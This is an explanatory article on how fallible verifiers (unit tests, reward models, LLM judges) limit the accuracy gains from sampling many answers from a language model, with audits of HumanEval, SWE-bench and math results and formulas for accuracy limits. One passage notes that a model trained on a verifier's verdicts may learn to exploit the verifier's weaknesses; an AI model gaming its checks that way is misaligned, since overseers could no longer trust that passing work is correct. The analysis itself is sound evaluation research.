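# How fallible verifiers limit the gains from sampling more, and more varied, answers

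## Generating many answers and keeping one

Repeated sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A language model chooses each piece of its output partly at random, so two runs on the same question can give different answers, one right and one wrong. A repeated-sampling system runs the model many times on one problem and uses a rule to choose which answer to submit. The technique is a form of test-time scaling, also called inference scaling, which means spending more computation when a model answers rather than during training. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls this branch of test-time scaling "parallel scaling" and describes it as a set of independently generated answers plus a mechanism for selecting one of them.

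### One exercise, five programs

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python exercises. Each comes with a few unit tests, which run a program on a fixed input and compare its output with the expected one. Exercise 30 asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Suppose a model writes five programs for it. One crashes, two return the wrong numbers, one is right, and one picks out the positive numbers but also converts each to an integer.

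That last program is a real output of CodeGen-6B, an older code-writing model, and appears in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). Given the list 0.5, −4, 2, it returns 0 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 2. The original tests for the exercise contain only whole numbers, so the program passes. A system that keeps whatever passes the tests now has two programs to choose from and no test result that distinguishes them.

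In this example, the model is the generator, each program is a candidate, and N, the number of candidates, is five. The unit tests are the verifier, which can be anything outside the answer that accepts, rejects or scores it. The integer-converting program is a false positive, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts (here one of four). The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts (one of one). Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct (one of two).

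Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct, and selected accuracy is the share for which the submitted answer is correct. Exercise 30 counts in full towards coverage, but a system that chooses at random between the two accepted programs submits the correct one only half the time.

Coverage can only rise as N grows. If every candidate for a problem has the same independent chance *p* of being correct, the chance that at least one of N is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. When *p* is 5%, that chance is 40% for ten candidates and 99.4% for a hundred. Selected accuracy, which is what the user gets, is not guaranteed to rise with N.

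### Verdicts, scores and votes

Unit tests pass or fail each program separately. A system with this kind of verifier can resample, which means drawing candidates until one passes. If none passes, it can submit nothing.

Other verifiers give a score. A reward model is trained to give an answer a number for its quality or correctness. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess whether an answer is correct or good, can give either a verdict or a score. Scores are usually used for best-of-N, which means drawing N candidates and submitting the one with the highest score. This method always submits an answer, even when all N candidates are wrong, unless the designer sets a minimum score, which makes the verifier accept or reject answers as well as rank them. In a failure specific to best-of-N, accuracy can fall as N grows even though the winning scores keep rising.

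Majority voting needs no external verifier, because the system submits the final answer that the most candidates share. This suits problems that end in a number or a short phrase, but it is of little direct use for programs, since two programs can do the same job with different code. Voting also measures only agreement, and the most common answer can be wrong.

### Why wrong rejections are usually cheaper

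A verifier is sound if every proof or answer it accepts is correct. The standard example is a proof checker such as Lean, which mechanically checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. It may still fail to accept some valid proofs, for instance by running out of time. Unit tests, reward models and LLM judges also accept some wrong answers, which is more troublesome than failing to accept correct ones.

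Suppose a generator is right on 10% of draws, and a verifier with no false positives rejects half of the correct answers. Only 5% of draws are then both correct and accepted, so the system needs 45 draws for a 90% chance of getting at least one such answer, compared with 22 if the verifier made no mistakes. False positives limit accuracy however many draws are allowed, because resampling stops at the first accepted candidate and the system submits it even if it is wrong. Drawing more doesn't change the chance that a wrong candidate passes.

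Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found the same asymmetry in a related question, how to divide a fixed budget of attempts among many problems. The benefit of a well-informed division remained when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. Even a 5% rate matters on hard problems, because nearly all candidates are wrong. If a model is right on 2 draws in 100, the verifier accepts about five wrong answers for every two correct ones.

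The asymmetry depends on being able to sample another answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed a software agent's attempts to resolve real bug reports, with a language model judging each proposed fix. When the agent had one attempt per bug, filtering through the judge lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct fixes and the agent could not try again. Stroebl and colleagues raise the possibility that a verifier rejects every correct answer to some problem, in which case only false positives can get through, but they say it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

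### Where the hope came from

Much of the enthusiasm for large-scale sampling goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues. They tested models on five tasks: school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, harder problems from the MATH benchmark, MATH problems restated for Lean, competitive programming problems from CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, where a model must edit code to fix real software issues. On the first four, they ran two Llama-3 models 10,000 times per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a whole session of reading and editing files, they ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct only 250 times per problem. Every attempt at a problem used the same prompt and ran independently of the others.

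Coverage rose smoothly on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Very weak models also made large gains, with Pythia-160M rising from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. However, the Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries, so sampling does not give a model an ability it lacks entirely. Brown and colleagues fitted many of the curves with the form *c* ≈ exp(*ak^b*), where *c* is coverage, *k* is the number of samples, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. For the Llama-3 and Gemma models, coverage grew almost linearly with the logarithm of *k*, so each tenfold increase in samples added roughly the same number of percentage points.

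Sampling more answers could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

Coverage climbs slowly because the problems vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar calculates that Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right on 27% of draws for an average MATH problem. If all problems were equally hard, ten draws would give 96% coverage. They give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample. The coverage gained after hundreds or thousands of draws therefore comes from problems on which correct answers are rare, which makes selection difficult under any rule.

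In the programming tasks, Brown and colleagues used the same tests to verify candidates and to measure accuracy, so a false positive counted as a success. The 56% is therefore the share of issues with at least one fix that passes the tests. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the false positives they found on HumanEval "would have been invisible" had they measured accuracy with the original tests. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems have tests that give different results on different runs of the same code, though leaving those problems out changed little. In CodeContests they found false negatives. The tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct, in many cases because the problem allows several valid outputs and the tests accept only one.

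### The gap between coverage and selected accuracy

GSM8K and MATH have known final answers, so researchers can measure coverage, but a deployed system would have no automatic checker for such problems. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer on these datasets: majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, while the method that improved most over that range went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar used the released samples and found that majority voting scored about 43% where coverage reached 98%. The two studies' results differ by a couple of points, or two or three problems out of 128, while the gap between majority voting and coverage is about 55 points.

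Iyengar writes the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists times the chance that the system selects it if it does. In the figures from Brown and colleagues, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the first factor from 82.9% to 98.44% but lowered the second from about 49% (40.50/82.9) to about 42% (41.41/98.44). The two changes nearly cancelled, so the chance of success rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

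Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as samples accumulate, voting settles on the model's most common answer, so its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct. If 10% of samples for a problem give the right answer and 30% give one particular wrong answer, a hundred samples will almost certainly include the right answer, but it will almost certainly lose the vote, and both outcomes become more likely with more samples.

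A reward model can in principle score a rare answer above a common one, so rarity alone does not explain why reward models fail to select rare correct answers. A better verifier could also have used the reasoning in the samples. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions from GSM8K samples with correct final answers and found that over 90% followed valid steps, including most of those on problems the model rarely got right.

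*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) studies the problem in a small controlled experiment. It uses a fixed pool of 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions, all from one small model, and flips a given share of a perfect verifier's verdicts at random.

| How the system picks from 32 answers | Selected accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 20.9% |
| Majority voting | 45.5% |
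| Perfect verifier (equal to coverage) | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| Verifier that checks only the answer's format | 21.3% |

A verifier that is right 90% of the time loses 24 of the 56 points that a perfect one would have added. One that is right 70% of the time does much worse than voting, which needs no verifier. This happens because about four in five of the 16,384 answers are wrong, so even a 10% error rate produces some 1,300 false positives. Simulating errors as random flips also understates the problem. Iyengar notes that with real verifiers, every judge tends to accept the same plausible wrong answer, so asking again does not average out the error.

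A missing correct answer and a poor selection need different fixes. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates the causes for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, using up to 500 candidates per task and tests written by a model. Sometimes the selection rule wastes information in the test results. Sometimes the tests are at fault. Even the best possible use of their results left accuracy between 5.4 and 18.6 points below coverage, depending on the benchmark, because wrong and correct programs often behaved identically on them. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, 57% of tasks had no correct candidate after 500 attempts, so better checking could not have helped on those tasks.

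The central problem is that a larger pool contains more correct answers but also more convincing wrong ones, and only the selected answer counts. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) states formally that if a selector has no information about which candidates are good, no number of extra samples from the same generator will provide it.

### Exploitation without intent

Sampling many answers and selecting one can produce what researchers often call "exploiting" the verifier, even without any intent to cheat. The integer conversion in exercise 30, for example, is an ordinary bug. The tests remove programs whose bugs show up on whole numbers, so any wrong program that survives has a bug the tests cannot catch. Training a model on a verifier's verdicts differs because the model may then learn to produce answers that exploit the verifier's weaknesses, as Stroebl and colleagues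 warn. Sampling alone doesn't change the generator, but each extra draw is another chance to get a bug that the tests miss. If one draw in a hundred contains such a bug, the chance of getting at least one rises from 1% with a single draw to 87% with 200.

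## Measuring how often the verifier is fooled

The integer-converting program from exercise 30 is wrong but passes its tests, so the results don't reveal the error. To find out how often this happens, we have to check the same answers with a stricter method and compare the verdicts. For code, the stricter method is usually a longer set of tests. For mathematics, it can be a list of known answers. Where no such list exists, an expert can read the answers. The system must not use the stricter check to choose its answers, because the chosen answers would then include errors that this check also misses, and the verifier would seem to be fooled less often than it is.

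### False-positive rate and precision

A real set of verdicts shows how the two measures differ. Iyengar analysed released answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had answered each problem 100 times, and eight LLM judges had ruled on the answers. About 11,000 of the 50,000 answers were wrong. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. The table below, called a confusion table, gives the counts those rates imply, to the nearest hundred.

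| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 36,300 | 2,700 | 39,000 |
| Wrong answers | 5,600 | 5,400 | 11,000 |
| Total | 41,900 | 8,100 | 50,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, 5,600 out of 11,000, or 51%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, 36,300 out of 41,900, or 87%. Precision is high even though the judge accepted half of the wrong answers, mostly because 78% of the generator's answers were correct to begin with.

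If *p* is the share of answers that are correct, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If the two rates stayed the same but the generator were right on only 10% of draws, precision would be 17%. Precision therefore depends on both the generator and the verifier, so a figure measured with one generator doesn't carry over to another.

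It may not carry over to other problems either. Stroebl and colleagues report that HumanEval's own tests accept about 25% of the wrong programs written by Llama 3.1 8B. The model is right on 87% of draws for the easier exercises and 13% for the harder ones. If the tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones in both groups, precision is 96% on the easier exercises and 37% on the harder ones.

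Totals over all answers can therefore overstate a system's accuracy. In the MATH-500 data, 87% of accepted answers are correct, but a system that picks among the accepted answers to each problem gets about 81% of problems right. The first figure is higher because most accepted answers come from easy problems, while selected accuracy counts each problem once.

### A hidden test suite for short programs

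Stroebl and colleagues measured false positives on HumanEval and on MBPP, another collection of simple Python tasks. Each benchmark's original tests served as the verifier. The stricter check was EvalPlus, in which Jiawei Liu and colleagues (2023) had added many more tests to both benchmarks. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false positive.

Stroebl and colleagues used at least 200 programs from each model per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise. They drew 1,000 per HumanEval exercise from Command Light, a weak model, but a substantial share of exercises still had no program that passed. Precision is undefined for these exercises because there are no accepted programs. They therefore also calculated bounds by assuming that, if any programs had been accepted, either all or none of them would have been correct.

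The extended tests also had faults. The EvalPlus team had already dropped 21 broken MBPP tasks, leaving 378. Stroebl and colleagues removed another 28 on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on large numbers, so keeping these tasks would have made correct programs look like false positives. They also removed 29 MBPP tasks and 14 HumanEval exercises on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. On the remaining 321 tasks and 150 exercises, the verifier had no false negatives.

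Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. This share fell almost linearly as a model's single-attempt accuracy rose, across several model families. Much of this pattern came from exercises with poor tests. The original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, and models differed more on these. Stroebl and colleagues assume that a program is correct if it passes every extended test, so any bugs those tests also miss would make the true precision lower than measured.

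They also read a random sample of ten false positives. Logical errors were common. Code Llama 7B, asked to sort a list of number words such as "three" and "one", wrote a program that drops repeated words. GPT-3.5, asked for the difference between the first even and the first odd number in a list, wrote one that returns the absolute value and so loses the sign. Other programs failed on an empty input or were too slow for the larger inputs in the extended tests.

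Some of these failures are debatable. In one exercise, a program stops with an error when it receives an empty list, while the extended tests require it to return an empty list. In another, the task is to find all words of at least four characters, and the program fails because it leaves a full stop attached to the last word. Stricter tests can require more than the task description does, so some measured false positives are disagreements about what the user wanted. Stroebl and colleagues expect this ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike, but did not test this.

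False positives also tended to be worse code in ways that the tests do not measure. In a separate experiment on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues told the models to follow one style guideline at a time and sampled 50 programs per exercise. The guidelines covered two conventions for naming variables, the length of lines and functions, and comments on each line. Programs that passed only the original tests broke the guidelines more often than fully correct ones, across models and guidelines. Harder exercises might explain some of the difference, since they could produce both more bugs and untidier code. Either way, the untidier code is another drawback of false positives for whoever has to maintain it.

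### Stronger models and the false-positive rate

Iyengar's result looks like the opposite, but he measures a different quantity, the share of *wrong* answers that the tests accept. On HumanEval, he finds that this false-positive rate rises with capability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and false-positive rate is 0.97, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who do describe a strong correlation between a model's accuracy and its "false positive rate". But they use the term for the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong (one minus precision), which falls as models improve.

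Both results can be true of the same models. Suppose that the weaker model is right on 10% of draws and the stronger one on 88%, and that the tests accept every correct program. These accuracies are assumptions for the sake of the example, while the false-positive rates are Iyengar's. Out of 1,000 programs from each model:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 100 | 880 |
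| Wrong programs | 900 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 13.5 | 37.2 |
| Precision | 88% | 96% |

A wrong program from the stronger model is about 20 times as likely to pass as one from the weaker model. But the stronger model writes so few wrong programs that they make up a smaller share of its accepted programs.

The odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the odds that any answer is correct, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *t*/*f*. From the weaker to the stronger model, *p*/(1 − *p*) rises 66-fold, from 1/9 to more than 7, while *t*/*f* falls by a factor of about 21. The odds that an accepted answer is correct therefore rise about threefold.

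Precision can fall even when accuracy rises. If a new model raised accuracy from 50% to 60% while the false-positive rate rose from 10% to 20%, precision would fall from 91% to 88%. Stroebl and colleagues found that precision rose with capability on two benchmarks of short programs, but a designer can't assume the same for another task or verifier.

One likely reason a stronger model's wrong answers pass more often is that more of them are near misses. A weak model's failures are often obvious, such as a crash, and almost any test catches them. A strong model's remaining errors may also fall mainly on exercises with poor or ambiguous tests, since it solves most of the others.

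Iyengar took both the programs and the verdicts for HumanEval and MBPP from Stroebl and colleagues' release, so his results on these benchmarks are not independent confirmation. He also lists 164 HumanEval exercises and 399 MBPP tasks, the totals before any exclusions, so faults in the extended tests may inflate some of his rates.

CodeContests provides a further test. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from the release by Brown and colleagues, using each problem's public tests as the verifier and the full set of tests as the truth. The false-positive rate again rose with accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the correlation on HumanEval because it covers only three models, which would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The truth standard is also imperfect, because Brown and colleagues found that some of the full tests reject correct solutions. Any such solution that passed the public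 tests would count here as a false positive.

With reward models, the effect seems to come from where the designer sets the passing threshold. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With one fixed threshold per reward model, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19. When he instead set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9, which is what chance would produce.

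This happens because reward models tend to give the larger model's answers higher scores, whether they are right or wrong. A threshold chosen for the smaller model is then too lenient for the larger one. Raising the threshold fixes the problem, but the designer needs some answers already labeled right or wrong to find the new value. Unit tests that only pass or fail a program have no threshold to adjust.

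### Patches that pass SWE-bench's tests

Exercises of a few lines might be unusually easy or unusually hard to test well. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined changes to real software, using SWE-bench Verified, 500 issues from the SWE-bench benchmark that human reviewers had screened for quality. Three software agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, had attempted the issues, and 877 of their patches (proposed code changes) had passed the benchmark's tests. The audit applied three stricter checks in turn.

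Wang, Pradel and Liu first ran more of the software developers' own tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something elsewhere. Running all the test files showed that 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) were wrong. To avoid blaming a patch for an unreliable test, they repeated the relevant tests 20 times on the developers' own fix. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as checks for stray spaces at the end of a line.

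Next, they checked whether each patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. Their tool, PatchDiff, prompts a language model to write tests that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A difference does not prove that a patch is wrong, because the developers' fix is only one way to resolve an issue, so they finished by inspecting a sample of 77 of these patches by hand. Of those, 22 were definitely wrong, four were correct, and 51 remained uncertain because the issue did not specify the behaviour in dispute.

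One of the wrong patches concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Users had reported that creating a point could fail with an error about imaginary coordinates even when the coordinates were real numbers. This happened only when automatic evaluation was switched off. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, but CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. That removed the false error but also let the library accept points with imaginary coordinates. Like this one, half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. Another six fixed the reported problem only for some inputs.

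Extrapolating from the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the patches that pass are wrong, which inflates the agents' reported success rates by about six percentage points. This estimate counts every uncertain patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would give about 31%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, and better tests alone could not determine it, because nobody wrote down what the software should do in the disputed cases.

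The 11.0% is again a share of accepted answers, so the precision is 89%. If all the attempts that failed the tests were truly wrong, then about 720 of the 1,500 attempts were wrong. The tests accepted about 96 of those, a false-positive rate of roughly 13%.

Errors of this size can also distort comparisons between systems. Learn-by-interact led OpenHands by 7.2 percentage points on the benchmark, but by only 2.2 points without the patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. Excluding all of those patches is harsh because some are fine, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on what the tests leave out.

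These agents never saw the tests, which probably helped. In older research on automatic program repair, tools received the test suite and searched for a change that would pass it. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which Martinez and colleagues checked 84 passing patches from such tools by hand and found only 11 correct. A repeated-sampling system that keeps whatever passes a given set of tests is closer to this older setup than to a single SWE-bench attempt.

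### Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

Known answers are usually a safer standard than tests for a user who needs only the number, but matching one doesn't show that the working is sound. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, treat the match with the known answer as the verifier and a person reading each step as the stricter check. They define a false positive as a solution with the right final answer but seriously flawed reasoning. Their "false positive rate" is the share of such solutions among those with the right answer, so it too is one minus precision.

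The annotators looked for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misread concepts, and ignored slips that did not matter to the result. On a problem from AIME, an American competition for strong school students, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct listed seven steps, such as "derive a formula" and "simplify the formula", carried out none of them, and gave the correct answer, 245. The published problem may have been in the model's training data. In another example, a smaller model had to find the whole-number part of a sum equal to about 3.85. It miscalculated the sum as 3.32 but still gave the correct answer, 3.

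The experiments drew up to 256 candidates per problem from general-purpose Llama models and from Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialise in mathematics. Accuracy generally rose with more candidates whether or not the annotators checked the reasoning, but the gap between the two measures persisted. For the largest Qwen model, a larger share of the correct answers came from flawed reasoning on harder benchmarks. On AIME, the general-purpose models produced more of these flawed solutions than the mathematical ones. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did worse than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped steps and made logical errors. Model size is therefore a poor guide to how trustworthy the accepted answers are.

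With the largest Qwen model on AIME, coverage was far above best-of-N accuracy when only final answers counted, but the gap was smaller when the annotators also required sound reasoning. For some of the problems that seem solvable with enough samples, a candidate reached the right number through faulty reasoning. Brown and colleagues found mostly valid reasoning, but on GSM8K, which is much easier than AIME.

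Human reading is expensive, but language models were not yet a good substitute in this study. Wang and colleagues asked three models, including GPT-4o, to find the flawed solutions in a set of 453 that humans had checked, and none did so satisfactorily. The study did not include models trained to reason at length before answering, which are now common, so its rates may not apply to them. It also counts skipped steps as errors, which a user who asked only for an answer, not a justification, might forgive. A designer has to decide which of the two the user is asking for before measuring anything.

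### What to record in a pilot

A pilot applies the same method to the system that someone intends to deploy. The designer collects a small set of representative problems, runs the generator and the verifier on them, and labels every answer with the stricter check. Iyengar typically uses between 8 and 64 answers per problem. Each record needs:

- the problem, and the model, prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer;
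- the verifier's verdict, or its raw score if it gives one;
- the verdict of the stricter check, with "uncertain" as a permitted label.

Raw scores let the designer change the threshold later without rerunning the verifier. If several judges rule on the same answer, or one judge rules several times, the record should include each ruling, since an average would hide how often the rulings all contain the same mistake.

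Both accepted and rejected answers need labels. A team that labels only the answers the verifier accepted, as in the audit of SWE-bench patches, can calculate precision but has to guess the false-positive and true-positive rates. It needs those rates to predict how precision would change on harder problems.

The pilot should also keep results separate for each problem, because a verifier's error rates can vary with difficulty. One judge of software patches, for example, was more lenient on easy issues. Averaging across problems can also make a forecast less accurate. Iyengar predicted how much accuracy on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, would improve if nine judge calls replaced one, with 64 candidates per question. He forecast a gain of 10.0 percentage points using average judge rates and 4.6 using each question's own results, and the true gain was 4.8.

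Sample size matters most for the false-positive rate, because only wrong answers can be used to measure it. A generator that is right 88% of the time has to produce more than 800 answers to yield 100 wrong ones. Even if the verifier rejects all 100, and the answers are independent, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. On hard problems, even a 3% rate can leave most accepted answers wrong. Many wrong answers to the same few problems provide even less information, because they tend to repeat the same mistakes, so adding problems usually helps more than adding answers per problem.

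A pilot's results apply to one generator and can go out of date when that generator changes. Suppose a team measured a false-positive rate of 1.5% with the weaker model in the example above, then switched to the stronger one and kept the old figure. It would expect 0.2% of accepted programs to be wrong, but the true share would be 4%, 20 times as high, even though the tests had not changed. A new prompt can have a similar effect, as Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge, so the team should repeat the pilot after any change that could alter the kinds of mistakes the generator makes.

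## Calculating the highest accuracy a pass-or-fail verifier allows

A pilot gives three numbers for each problem: the chance *p* that a candidate is correct, the true-positive rate *t* and the false-positive rate *f*. These are enough to calculate the highest accuracy resampling can reach on that problem, even with an unlimited budget.

### Accuracy on one problem

A candidate is correct and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and wrong but accepted with probability *f*(1 − *p*). The verifier therefore accepts a candidate with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*).

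Suppose the system draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If none passes, it submits nothing, which counts as a failure. The chance that at least one candidate passes is 1 − (1 − *s*)^N. Whichever accepted candidate the system picks, it is correct with probability *a*/*s*, however many others passed. Multiplying the two gives

selected accuracy = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^N).

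As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so accuracy rises towards a limit of *a*/*s*, which is the verifier's precision on that one problem. Extra draws raise accuracy only by making the system more likely to submit an answer, because the chance that a submitted answer is right doesn't depend on N.

Iyengar proves this formula and shows that it also covers a system that stops at the first accepted candidate. If every candidate is given a random arrival time, choosing at random among the accepted candidates is the same as taking the first accepted one to arrive. The two systems are therefore equally accurate, but the one that stops early needs fewer draws, 1/*s* on average if the number isn't capped.

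Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, arrive at the same limit from a different direction, by asking how far a verifier can shift a generator's output towards correct answers. Their result can be rearranged to give the most that resampling can add to the accuracy of a single unfiltered attempt:

*a*/*s* − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)/*s*.

If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, *t* − *f* is zero and so is the gain. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, resampling gives lower accuracy than submitting the first draw.

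### An easier and a harder problem

For example, a verifier might accept every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, so *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.1. The generator might be right on 30% of draws for one problem and 2% for another.

| Candidates drawn | Coverage, *p* = 0.3 | Selected accuracy, *p* = 0.3 | Coverage, *p* = 0.02 | Selected accuracy, *p* = 0.02 | Average coverage | Average selected accuracy |
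|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 2% | 2% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 83% | 73% | 10% | 8% | 46% | 40% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 18% | 12% | 58% | 46% |
| 100 | 100% | 81% | 87% | 17% | 93% | 49% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 81% | 100% | 17% | 100% | 49% |

On the harder problem, a hundred draws have an 87% chance of including a correct answer, but the system submits a correct one only 17% of the time. The draws contain on average two correct answers and 98 wrong ones, about ten of which pass the verifier.

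A system that stops at the first accepted answer needs only 8.5 draws on average for this problem, compared with 50 if the verifier were perfect, but the answer it accepts is wrong five times out of six.

Average accuracy over the two problems cannot exceed 49%. The harder problem accounts for about 42 of the 51 points lost. It also accounts for almost all the coverage gained after the first few draws, so that coverage adds little accuracy. Going from 10 to 100 draws adds 36 points of average coverage but 3 points of average accuracy. A benchmark with many hard problems will therefore have a low limit even if the verifier looks good on the easy ones.

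The designer has to calculate a limit for each problem and then average the limits. Putting the average *p* of 16% into the formula instead gives a limit of 66%, which is 17 percentage points too high.

We can also run the calculation backwards to find the false-positive rate a verifier needs. For an accuracy limit of 90%, the rate can be no more than 4.8% on the easier problem and 0.23% on the harder one, or about one wrong answer accepted in every 440.

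### Wrong rejections also lower the limit

Rejecting correct answers increases the number of draws needed, but it lowers the limit only if the verifier also passes some wrong answers. The limit then depends on the ratio *t*/*f*, so halving *t* lowers it exactly as much as doubling *f*. On the harder problem, either change cuts the limit from 17% to 9%.

False positives are still usually the bigger worry, because *f* varies far more than *t*. Accepting 80% of correct answers instead of all of them lowers *t*/*f* by a fifth, but Iyengar's false-positive rates on HumanEval differed between generators by a factor of about 20.

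Making a verifier stricter therefore raises the limit only if it cuts *f* by a larger proportion than *t*. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad mathematics in which two versions of the Nemotron-3-Ultra model each judge a proof eight times. The system accepts the proof only if all 16 judgments are favourable. Its developers chose this rule because the verifier's output determines when the search stops, so one kind of error does more harm than the other.

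They also tried adding eight judgments from a third, more permissive version. In an audit of 300 proofs, 25 had passed the original panel. The extra judgments removed two of these, both of which had received full marks from an independent jury. The new rule was stricter but had a lower accuracy limit, because *t* fell and *f* did not. With only 25 accepted proofs to start from, this is a small test.

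### When a weak model cannot match a strong one

Resampling is often attractive because many attempts by a cheap, weak model might replace one attempt by an expensive, strong model. According to Stroebl and colleagues, no number of attempts will let the weak model catch up if the strong model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the weak model's accuracy among answers that pass the verifier. In the notation above, the condition is that the strong model's *p*, averaged over problems, exceeds the weak model's average *a*/*s*.

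On the easier problem in the table, the weak model could draw six candidates and match a strong model that is right 75% of the time. It could never match one that is right 85% of the time, because its accuracy cannot exceed 81%.

Stroebl and colleagues applied the condition to their HumanEval and MBPP data, with GPT-4o as the strong model. In many cases, the weaker model's limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. This result is most certain where GPT-4o's accuracy also exceeds the upper bound that allows for exercises with no passing program.

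This result is about models available in 2024. The condition is arithmetic, so it still applies, but the list of models that meet it goes out of date. Both sides of the comparison need to be measured again for current models and for any other set of tests.

The condition also matters for the cost comparison by Brown and colleagues, in which five attempts with a DeepSeek model cost less than one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored higher (29.6% against 26.7%). DeepSeek's lead would disappear if the share of passing patches that are truly correct were about 10% lower for DeepSeek than for Claude (for example, 90% against 100%).

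### How soon accuracy levels off

If *f* is above some minimum on every problem, accuracy levels off quickly, because even on a problem the generator never solves, some wrong answer will soon pass and end the search. Iyengar proves that the gap between accuracy and its limit then shrinks at least exponentially with N. If that minimum is 10% and *t* is also at least 10%, 44 draws bring accuracy to within 1% of its limit.

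Bae encountered this effect when dividing a budget among hard problems, with an average of 16 attempts each. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a problem the generator cannot solve has a 56% chance of producing an accepted wrong answer within 16 attempts. Accepted wrong answers removed most of these unsolvable problems from the pool, and eventually no problems were left to work on under any method of dividing the budget.

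Accuracy can keep rising over many more draws if *f* is zero or nearly zero on many problems. Suppose a generator solves each of ten problems on 2% of draws. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers on every problem, the limit on accuracy is 17%. If it accepts every wrong answer on one problem and none on the other nine, the average false-positive rate is still 10%, but the limit is 90%. Accuracy on those nine problems equals coverage, so a hundred draws per problem give an overall accuracy of 78%.

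For benchmarks with many rates close to zero, Iyengar guarantees only that the gap shrinks as a power of N, so closing most of it could take very many draws. This is a worst case, and the gap may close faster.

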